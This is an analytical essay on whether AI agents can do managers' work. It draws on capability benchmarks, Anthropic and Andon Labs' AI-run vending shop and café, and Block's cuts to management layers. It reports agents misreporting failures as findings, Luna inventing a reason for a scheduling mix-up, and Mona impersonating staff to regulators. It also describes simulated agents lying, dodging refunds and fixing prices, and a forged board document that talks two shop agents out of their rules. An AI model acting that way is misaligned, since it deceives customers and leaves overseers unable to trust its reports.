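Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard either. The two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, so a top score on general tests did not mean a model could do the institute's work unaided.

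Hong and colleagues report that a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The requirements are also unequal. For example, models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

The most revealing mistake occurred in a pilot experiment, a small trial that researchers run before committing to a full study. GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The payroll firm's product owner would make the same mistake if he tried out the tip calculator with a few restaurants, the button didn't work for a fifth of them, and he concluded that those restaurants had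 no interest in tips. The firm might then cancel a feature that customers wanted.

Fable 5.1 failed at a design task for a different reason. Epoch gave it many examples of the institute's style and asked for a graphic, and it put everything into one crowded chart. Epoch's designer made a simple one. The designer's skill was largely in deciding what the reader didn't need, and a product owner with thirty possible features needs a similar skill.

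In general the models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at tasks that required judgement or learning from examples. This fits the objection that the methods behind coding models work less well for the roles above the programmer. But the models did part of every kind of work, and a person may finish sooner by correcting a draft than by starting from nothing.

Epoch's average also understates progress. The institute removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff have now partly automated that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep producing low scores even as AI takes over more of the job. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, which has a similar effect.

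### Whether AI can check the work

If AI could reliably recognise bad work, a firm would need fewer people to review AI's work. The Center for AI Safety tried to build such a reviewer, mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. The reviewer, an AI agent, opened the AI's work and the professional's in the proper software, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, as human graders had, and then tried it on two newer models.

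| Model | Projects that human graders passed | Projects that the automated judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.33%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of more than two. At least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects it passed were failures by the human standard. A firm that paid for every project the judge accepted would therefore have paid mostly for failed work.

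The judge had the same weaknesses as the agents it was grading. A reviewer has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes in it to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake, and current agents are still poor at operating such software. Older models often failed in obvious ways, with missing or corrupted files. Newer ones produce work that looks right at first, so a judge adjusted to the older models is too lenient with them. A firm that checked an automated judge once and then upgraded the models doing the work might not notice that the judge was now too lenient.

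Automated review works better for comparing models and for improving work before people review it. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, so researchers can use it to check whether a new model is an improvement. The second agent that sent work back for revision also raised the quality of what the graders saw. The Center for AI Safety notes that on GDPval's office documents, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. AI can therefore take over some of a reviewer's work, especially with text, but these results don't justify letting it make the final decision to accept a delivery.

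They also don't show that accountability made the human reviewers better. The graders lost nothing if they passed a bad project, and in the original study they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each one. They did better because they could use the software and see what was wrong. That advantage may shrink. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that completes web tasks on a computer 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, although speed alone would not have exposed the fake bathroom. If a later AI judge makes as few errors as the graders, supporters of human review will need a reason other than ability.

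### One general ability or several

If Shumer is right about general ability, the models that program best should also tend to be the best at other work. Recent results don't follow this pattern closely.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Fable 5.1 tied for first place, succeeding in 58 of 63 attempts. But it scored only 46.2% on a test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* that requires models to read specialised charts like those doctors, engineers and traders use. That was about 25 points below Google's Gemini 4 Argon (71.6%) and GPT-6 Astra (71%).

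A model can also lead in professional work without leading in software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering. An employer who used coding scores to choose a model for legal work could easily choose the wrong one.

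Even so, models do seem to improve at many things at once. All three newer models on the Remote Labor Index scored above every earlier one, and the Center for AI Safety saw better jewellery designs, smoother animation and more accurate floor plans. On Surge AI's chart test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 53.6%, compared with 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shared ability that grows with each generation, plus strengths and weaknesses specific to each model, would explain both the general improvement and the uneven rankings. An average can hide this unevenness. At Epoch, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall score despite very different results with charts.

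It is harder to tell why models improve at programming and other professional work together. Models may learn habits from programming that help elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking each one, or developers may be training each new model on more kinds of work. These tests cannot distinguish the two explanations because none compares a model trained only on code with one also trained on other professions.

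The difference matters more for Shumer's argument than for Douglas and Bricken's, which doesn't require skill at programming to carry over to other fields. The uneven rankings are compatible with their view and even suggest that training aimed at a particular field has an effect. But the rankings weaken the simpler argument that AI can replace managers because it has already replaced programmers.

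### What a self-contained assignment leaves out

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could manage people, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require a team, such as project management. They also excluded open-ended jobs and jobs that depend on talking to the client. They left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, because graders had to judge everything on the spot.

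These rules are sensible for a test, but they exclude much of what a manager does. They also show that slow feedback hinders testing a model's decisions as well as training it. Scores on these tests, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would manage.

The assignments also begin after a manager has decided that the job is worth doing, collected the files and described the desired result. In the payroll firm, writing a specification for the tip calculator would make a good GDPval task. But the product owner first had to learn from restaurants that tips were a problem and decide that the other twenty-nine features could wait. When OpenAI removed some of the context from GDPval requests, such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. A product owner can ask what a vague request means, but the instructions for the Remote Labor Index forbid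 such questions.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But he points out that this standard excludes dealing with other people, and that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

Some newer tests come closer to continuous work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents work nine-hour days and must follow company rules as their duties change. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The best models can evidently keep working without new instructions for every task. But the product owner's choice of the tip calculator takes six months to succeed or fail, and during that time he has to deal with the engineers,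 the restaurants and the director who gave him the money.

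## An AI manager in charge of an AI shopkeeper

Running a shop involves some of the continuous work that single assignments leave out. This week's prices and stock affect next week's sales, customers argue, and the bank balance measures performance without a panel of experts having to agree. For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic opened a shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. At first one AI agent ran the shop alone, and later a second agent managed the first.

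### The shopkeeper alone

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop for an hourly fee.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains how Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was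 offering them again.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and models could fix most of the faults. It suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. It also warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons, which would be a serious problem if one supervised another.

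### Adding a manager

For the second phase, the developers changed many things at once. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists newer models (Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5), a database of customers and orders, stock records showing what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Another agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other custom goods. The business also expanded to New York and London.

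Claudius now had a boss, an agent running on the same model. The developers named it Seymour Cash, called it the chief executive and instructed it to put profit first. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Seymour set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, required Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and forbade profit margins below 50%. Seymour also made a subtraction error in that message, understating the remaining gap by about $64.

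People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also approved purchases, because the developers had deliberately given Claudius no means of paying. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at several companies, describes customers who copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because there too a person had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs' Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, nevertheless calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

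After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, but it approved nearly nine in ten. That approval rate alone does not prove that Seymour was lax, since a human manager whose staff asked only for sensible exceptions would also approve most of them. The refunds are more worrying. Seymour tripled their number and doubled the number of store credits, though some of the increase may reflect a growing business. A 20% discount on a $10 item gives up $2 of revenue, whereas a refund gives up all $10.

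In an interview for Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, described how the approvals came about. At first, Seymour was strict about margins. Claudius would then explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would allow an exception, and after enough messages the two agents would agree with each other. Sometimes they wrote to each other all night, and the subject drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence".

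### What made the shop profitable

Anthropic gave its own view of which changes had helped:

| Change | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to research price and delivery time before quoting | Among the changes that helped most |
| Better research tools | Helped a lot |
| A separate agent for custom goods | Worked well, partly because the roles were clear |
| Firmer instructions to the agents | Reduced unwise discounts and the night-time conversations |
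| An AI chief executive | Not much help, and possibly a hindrance |
| Newer models | No separate estimate |

The developers made these changes over the same months, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from each. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart in which steady weekly profits begin in October 2025. Seymour was already setting targets in the third quarter, so its arrival alone cannot explain the profits. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the newer model is a plausible cause. Customers had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts might have fallen somewhat even without a manager.

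The required price check worked better than Seymour's targets because it gave Claudius a specific step to take before each sale. An order not to sell at a loss doesn't help an agent that hasn't looked up what the item cost. Anthropic compared the procedures to bureaucracy, through which an organisation passes on what it has learned from earlier mistakes. A good manager might have written the checklist, but in this case the developers did.

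People also had to rescue the agents from bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour called the idea brilliant. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. This employee knew something that neither agent had taken into account, but nothing suggests that he or she was accountable for the shop's results. The episode is therefore evidence for the value of human knowledge, not human accountability.

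### The forged board papers

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try the system for three weeks, and they did their best to break it. According to the *Journal*'s *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the first version, running on Sonnet 3.7, ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave both away. Joanna Stern, who wrote the article, had to approve every purchase in that version, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. A reporter testing a machine has less reason than its owner to refuse such an order, and requiring approval protects a business only if the person approving wants the business to succeed.

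The second version used Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now spend up to $80 an order without asking a person, and Seymour supervised it. For a while the shop ran properly. Seymour ended a free promotion, and Claudius refused to cut prices. Then Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, posted a document that described the shop as a Delaware company whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She added minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, in which the board suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

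Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fraudulent. Seymour replied that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and told Claudius to accept nothing unless one of four named colleagues confirmed the meeting. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the suspension and everything in the shop became free.

The agents had therefore spotted the forgery and chosen a sensible response, but the confirmation they had demanded failed. The article does not say whether any of the four colleagues gave it. If none did, Seymour abandoned its own rule within a single conversation. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents may have lost track of earlier instructions because their context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) had filled up.

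If somebody did confirm the meeting, the rule was still poor, because all four people it relied on were customers who stood to get free snacks. One was apparently Rob Barry, an editor who had already talked the first version into charging nothing by citing a company rule he had made up. A useful confirmation would have had to come from outside the chat, for instance from Andon Labs, which had installed the system. Human approval of purchases offered no protection here, because the agents could give away existing stock without buying anything.

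A human shop manager could have caught the fraud more easily. She would know who had hired her, could phone them, and would remember that no board had ever met. A Delaware court used similar evidence in a real dispute over who controlled a company. According to Sidley's *Fake Corporate Records, No Control* (2026), the court found that a share register and a written consent were fabricated, and relied instead on forensic evidence and on how the parties had behaved over time.

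She would also have had a reason to make the call, because her job depended on the answer. But people with a lot to lose obey false authority too. Fortune (2026) reports that one business wired $243,000 after a phone call from a synthetic voice, and that a member of Italy's business elite sent nearly €1 million to scammers who had cloned the defence minister's voice. A person would probably have caught Long's crude forgery. A fixed rule requiring a call to the owner before any change of control would protect the shop against a better forgery more reliably than the manager's fear of losing her job.

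### The shops and cafés of 2026

Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses with human employees. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. According to SFist (2026), the agent in charge, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to make a profit with a budget of up to $100,000. Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona.

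Luna chooses the products, sets prices, deals with suppliers, hires staff and schedules their shifts. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the staff greet customers and restock the shelves. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, lists stock orders, agreements with artists and schedule changes that no person approved beforehand. The agent refers broken tools and uncertain questions of strategy to people the post calls "the Board".

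Luna has most of the real authority over daily business, but Andon Labs bears the losses, even though the post also claims that Luna owns the outcomes and Andon Market's website is signed "Luna, Owner". Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, as blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000 over the lease, nearly three times Luna's whole budget. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the two shop workers and guarantees their pay. This arrangement matches the weakest version of the chain-of-command argument, in which a person is accountable only at the top. Petersson expects large companies to move the same way, with senior executives keeping their jobs but having few colleagues beneath them.

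Neither business had become a financial success by the latest available accounts, and The Hustle describes both as struggling to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café earned 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. By early May its sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). However, new shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs has no comparable shop under a human manager, so these figures don't show that a person would have done better.

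The mistakes are better evidence of the agents' competence. PC Gamer reports that Mona was good at obtaining permits and arranging utilities, but on some days it ordered far too much bread and on others none. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and then suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Because they worked in the kitchen, they could see at once that the eggs were a mistake, but they had no authority over the orders.

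Other mistakes affected people outside the business. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison objects to experiments that burden outsiders.

One of Luna's errors also shows why an AI manager's explanations need checking. When Andon Labs' staff asked whether the shop was open one weekend, Luna answered that it was closing on weekends to give the team a rest. The founders told Latent Space that Luna had actually scheduled people to work and then lost track of the scheduling tool. Luna seems to have made up a kind reason to fit the mix-up, which is what the commenter on Masley's essay had warned about.

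### Whether newer models have fixed the faults

Project Vend can be read as evidence that these faults belonged to the models of 2025 and are disappearing. The shop's move from losses to profits supports this reading, as does Backlund's account that Claudius quoted sensible prices more often and needed less supervision after a later upgrade. By June 2026 Petersson was telling Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could run a vending machine much better.

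The closest parallel to the forgery came before a *Fortune* conference, when about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to mislead a newer agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. One of them produced a false letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo refused. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that Vendo knew who had authority over it. Vendo was also refusing requests for firearms and marijuana, and a model can reject improper goods without knowing who is in charge. Even the oldest Claudius at first refused to sell cigarettes to the *Journal*'s staff. Long succeeded by challenging who was in charge, and Lichtenberg does not describe anyone spending days trying that with Vendo.

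Vendo also had trouble with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. Luna's scheduling errors were similar. Newer models seem harder to fool, but they still struggle to keep track of many things at once, which is a large part of a manager's job.

Some behaviour has also become worse. In Andon Labs' simulations of competing businesses, newer models have lied, avoided paying refunds and agreed on prices with rivals. The founders consider this the more serious trend because it is growing as models improve. An AI shopkeeper that cheats customers may make money while exposing its owner to liability, so the owner would need someone to check profitable decisions as well as losing ones such as giving away stock.

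### Whether a second copy adds judgement

Anthropic takes the other view, that Seymour failed because it was built from the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Neither objected to the onion contract, both gave in over the forged minutes, and their long conversations made them more alike. Petersson guesses that both remained helpful assistants whatever their instructions said. As they wrote to each other for hours, their messages crowded out information from customers and suppliers.

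A manager's approval is most useful when the manager tends to make different mistakes from the subordinate. Human managers don't always meet this standard either, but they usually have their own sources of information and their own interests. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that an agent's decisions improved when Andon Labs staff or well-meaning customers reminded it of its profit goal, which is some evidence that an outside view helps. In another deployment, two agents worked under an AI chief executive for months without once trying to overrule or bypass it, so disobedience doesn't explain why none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then.

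The forgery complicates this reading, since both agents, though copies of the same model, recognised the fraud at first. Their difficulty was holding to that judgement under pressure. A second copy can also help by taking on some of the work, as Clothius did, which doesn't require independent judgement.

Newer models have changed the relationship in a similar way. Backlund said that, on the latest Sonnet model, Seymour was running new projects, such as a box of surprise items, while Claudius handled daily requests. They now worked as colleagues, and Seymour's supervision was less necessary because Claudius had become better at pricing. They still had trouble coordinating. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy something because Seymour would do it, but Claudius had already started the purchase and completed it before reading the message.

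This doesn't show whether an AI manager built from a different model would do better. Backlund admitted that Andon Labs had explored such arrangements too little. A proper test would give the same shopkeeper three managers in turn: a copy of itself, a model from another developer, and a person with a share in the profits. Customers would have to press equally hard for discounts each time. If the other developer's model refused bad requests as often as the person did, Seymour's failure would have come from sharing a model with Claudius, and a human manager would not be the only remedy.

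## Companies that cut management layers

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an AI shopkeeper an AI boss. Block, the American company behind the payment app Cash App and the Square card readers that many shops use, plans to have AI do the coordinating that managers used to do. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, published the plan weeks after the company announced in February 2026 that it would dismiss nearly half its staff.

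### The cuts and the reasons for them

Block cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000 (Fortune, 2026). Dorsey told shareholders that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company". The share price rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026).

But Block had been shrinking for two years by then. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by *Business Insider*, puts the staff at 13,000 in late 2023. Dorsey wrote at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) links this restructuring to a lagging share price. Less than three weeks before Dorsey announced the cut he attributed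 to AI, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported that hundreds of employees had learned during performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Nearly 3,000 of the roughly 7,000 jobs that Block has shed since 2023 were therefore gone before that cut.

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, responded to the suspicion that the company had overhired by citing its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) per employee. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'*, reports that this figure was about $500,000 in 2019 and barely changed while headcount grew sharply. By that measure, staff and business grew at about the same rate. However, a payments company should be able to process more payments without hiring in proportion, and Ahuja's defence is hard to reconcile with what Dorsey wrote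 in 2023.

Block's gross profit per employee is now heading for $2 million, and most of the recent rise comes from having fewer employees. The company forecasts gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, which is about $2.1 million each for 6,000 people but would be about $1.26 million each for 10,000. As long as profits hold up, layoffs raise the figure immediately, whatever AI contributes.

### Who decides what in Block's plan

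Dorsey wrote the plan with Roelof Botha, an adviser at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Munis (2026) sums it up as a forecast that middle management will go extinct. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* starts from the premise that hierarchies exist to carry information. Dorsey and Botha argue that one leader can direct only three to eight people, so large organisations add layers of managers who pass reports up and instructions down. In their view, if an AI system keeps a current picture of the whole company, nobody needs to relay that information.

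Dorsey and Botha think Block can build such a system because its employees work remotely and leave written records of their discussions, designs and plans. They call the resulting picture the company's "world model". A second model would describe customers based on their payments. Other software would then combine Block's existing services for a particular customer. For example, it might detect that a restaurant is about to run short of cash and offer it a loan with repayments that fit the season. They stress that no product manager would have decided to build that offer.

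The plan leaves three kinds of job. Individual contributors are specialists who build and run the systems. Directly responsible individuals, or DRIs, own a problem for a limited time. A DRI might have ninety days to stop a certain type of merchant from leaving, with full authority to take people from other teams. Player-coaches do technical work and help colleagues develop.

| What managers used to do | Who would do it under the plan |
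|---|---|
| Know what each team is doing and what is blocking it | The company world model |
| Keep different teams' work aligned | The company world model |
| Choose what to build next | Largely the software, from customer needs it could not meet |
| Set priorities and move staff between teams | DRIs |
| Make technical decisions | Individual contributors |
| Develop people | Player-coaches |
| Decide ethical, novel and very high-stakes questions | The people closest to the situation |

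Choosing what to build is the product owner's job, so this part of the plan comes closest to the substitution claim. The payroll firm's tip calculator shows how it might fail. If Block's software tried to help a restaurant but lacked the necessary tool, it would add that tool to the list of things to build. But if a restaurant works out tips on paper, its payments may show no trace of the problem. The payroll firm's product owner learned of the problem by asking. Dorsey and Botha accept that people can sense things a model cannot, but they don't explain how those observations would be weighed against the items on the software's list.

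Dorsey and Botha would reserve the gravest decisions for people, which is the middle version of the chain-of-command argument, but they don't explain who decides which ones qualify. They also don't say who appoints a DRI, who judges the results after ninety days or who can dismiss a specialist. Someone holds those powers in any company, whatever their title. UNU, the United Nations' university, describes an unnamed payments company, evidently Block, that abolished the titles of vice president, director and manager but still has two or three management layers.

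### Results at Block

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a May filing that contains Dorsey's letter to shareholders, reported that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to the company's live software in mid-April as in January. If the number of engineers fell by 40%, as the whole workforce did, total changes still rose by about half. However, the number of changes is weak evidence of whether customers wanted them.

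The share of software changes that caused an incident also fell, and was more than 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But Block announced the cuts on 26 February, so most of that quarter passed under the old structure. The improvement is therefore better evidence for the AI tools, and for the reliability work that Block also credits, than for having fewer managers. Block reports that the rate was still improving two months after the cuts, so losing so many people does not seem to have caused an early rise in faults.

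By early April, an AI system at Block called Builderbot was making 15% of the code changes almost alone. People only gave final approval before release, and Block does not report how often they refused. Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes, so the person giving approval may have been relying on one AI's review of another's work.

Block's gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter, and a measure of operating income that excludes restructuring and some other costs rose 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also credits Cash App and steady consumer spending. A lender earns income before it learns how many borrowers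 will default, and Block's loan losses are already rising. One strong quarter is therefore poor evidence that people or software at Block are making better decisions.

A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), concludes more confidently that AI is doing the dismissed staff's work, because spending on product development fell while profits rose. That spending fell by only 11%, to $636 million, after Block cut more than 40% of its workforce. Many of the people who left may have worked in other departments, and some of the money once spent on salaries may now go to AI. Block still expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the $495 million it has recorded in restructuring charges in about seven months.

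Dorsey says that Block now develops and ships products faster and that other businesses can copy the method, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Block has begun offering its internal AI tools to other companies as a product called Builderlab, so its reorganisation now also serves as advertising for those tools.

In February Dorsey defended making one deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust. On 4 November Block told more employees, including staff in customer operations and risk operations, that it was cutting their jobs. It did not disclose how many. The notice that *Business Insider* saw mentioned "shifting some reporting lines", so Block evidently still has reporting lines, but the notice did not announce the return of any management layer.

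Dorsey made the decision and is accountable to shareholders for it, but other people bore the first losses. He owns a large stake in Block, so he gained when the shares jumped. The American employees who lost their jobs in November could expect at least seven weeks' pay.

### Companies that brought managers back

Dorsey and Botha name three technology companies that had already tried to loosen or abolish hierarchy. Spotify, the music service, became known for small teams of mixed specialists, but moved back towards conventional management as it grew. Zappos, the shoe retailer, eliminated management titles and lost many employees. Valve, a video game maker, struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that these companies lacked technology that could carry information without managers.

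Google's experience suggests another explanation. David Garvin's 2013 *Harvard Business Review* article, *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management*, describes how the founders removed the company's engineering managers in 2002 and gave up within months because too many people were bringing expense reports and personal conflicts straight to Larry Page. Software can now handle the expense reports, but a quarrel between two engineers is harder, because each may know exactly what the other thinks and still need somebody with authority to settle it.

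These companies' retreats show that a company may not learn what its managers were doing until they have gone. But none of them had today's AI, so Block may not have to retreat as they did.

### Whether moving information was most of the job

Many people in business agree with Dorsey about what managers mostly do. A software engineer writing for MIT Sloan argues that companies created middle management to route information, and created departments because no one person could know everything. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the consultant Bret Greenstein, who thinks AI lets chief executives learn things as fast as anyone on a team, so "You don't really need a translator". The analyst Mark Vena calls much of management "workflow babysitting".

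Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, estimates that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people, and thinks software can now do that work. Managers also pass on information by email and in reports, so the share of their time spent on coordination may be higher. But his estimate leaves up to two-thirds of the week for other work, and the time a task takes doesn't measure its value. A product owner may need only ten minutes to reject a bad feature that would have occupied eight engineers for months.

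Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, now runs the AI company 01.AI. In *AI agents need middle managers too* (Lee, 2026), an October commentary for the *Financial Times*, he accepts that jobs built around moving and reconciling information must change once that work becomes cheap. But, as the title indicates, he thinks AI agents will need managers of their own.

In August, he had described those managers' role in a *People's Daily* article, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (roughly, "How to win in the AI age"; 李, 2026). He argued that companies should pick capable people who know the business, many of them existing middle managers, and make them DRIs, a term Dorsey and Botha also use. Each would direct a large number of AI workers, draw on several departments and take full responsibility for a business result. AI would work through the options and advise, and a person would make the final decision. Lee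 opposed leaving the reorganisation to the technology department, partly because that department cannot bear full responsibility if the reorganisation fails.

Despite their contrasting headlines, Lee and Dorsey both expect AI to take over coordination, and both want a named person to own each important problem. Lee even imagines start-ups with no middle layer, in which 70% to 80% of the core staff are directly responsible individuals (DRIs). They differ most over large, established companies. Lee recommends a gradual change that keeps what experienced managers know, and warns that a radical one could cause chaos. Block, Dorsey's company, cut more than 40% of its workforce before publishing its plan.

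Lee also gives a clearer reason for keeping people, which is accountability. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports a December interview in which Lee listed analysis, brainstorming and strategy among the work most at risk. He therefore accepts most of the claim that AI will be able to do people's work. He still wants a person behind every consequential task, answerable to shareholders, the board and management, because AI "can't take accountability" and unplugging a machine does not punish it.

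Lee invites chief executives to imagine adding 10,000 AI workers, each with an IQ of 300. But a DRI in charge of even a hundred of them could not follow their reasoning or check most of what they did, and might be responsible in name only, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. Lee's best answer is that a DRI is accountable for a business result, such as how many merchants leave, and can see whether that number is changing. This works when the number is available quickly and covers what matters, but less well if the agents keep merchants by offering loans that will fail a year later.

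### Where a removed manager's decisions go

When a company cuts a management post, the decisions its holder made remain. If the payroll firm dismisses its product owner, it still has to choose among thirty possible features, with enough engineers to build one. It could do so in several ways that would look the same on an organisation chart. The director could choose, although she is further from the restaurants. The engineers could choose, but they might favour what is interesting to build. A model could rank the features and leave someone to approve its list. Or the firm could choose by default, building whatever the loudest customer last asked for.

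With fewer layers, each remaining manager also directs more people. If there are two layers of managers between Dorsey and the rest of Block's 6,000 employees, each manager has about 18 direct reports on average, compared with eight or nine if there are three layers. Eighteen is more than twice the maximum that Dorsey and Botha consider manageable without AI. Whether Block's managers can still judge their people's work therefore depends on the quality of the company's world model, which the published results don't measure.

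Some of the jobs companies are cutting exist to check on other people. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, dismissed about 20% of its staff in May 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the vast majority of those dismissed were "measurers", among whom he included middle managers, lawyers, finance staff and internal auditors. He kept the engineers, whom he calls "builders". This is the opposite of the order implied by the substitution claim, in which AI replaces programmers before managers. The cuts also removed people whose job was to demand reasons for decisions. AI may well find more accounting errors than an auditor does, but a company still has to decide who will act on an error when the executive responsible would prefer to ignore it.

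Decisions can also pass to AI while people keep the formal authority. Michael Ioffe, who runs the start-up Arist, expects agents to recommend most major corporate changes within a few years, including layoffs, with an executive always making the final call. Sataua (2026) explains in *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off* that Arist's agents decide which employees to interview and how much weight to give their answers, and that they can question thousands of people in 72 hours. An executive who receives the result has not heard from those people herself, so unless she has other sources, much of the real authority has moved to the agents.

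*How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) summarises a survey of 775 leaders in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group. It reports that ownership of AI-related decisions is often inconsistent or unclear. The Conference Board advises companies to settle who owns these decisions and who is accountable for what AI produces. It also suggests that companies rethink how they make decisions instead of simply removing management layers.

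### How widespread the cuts are

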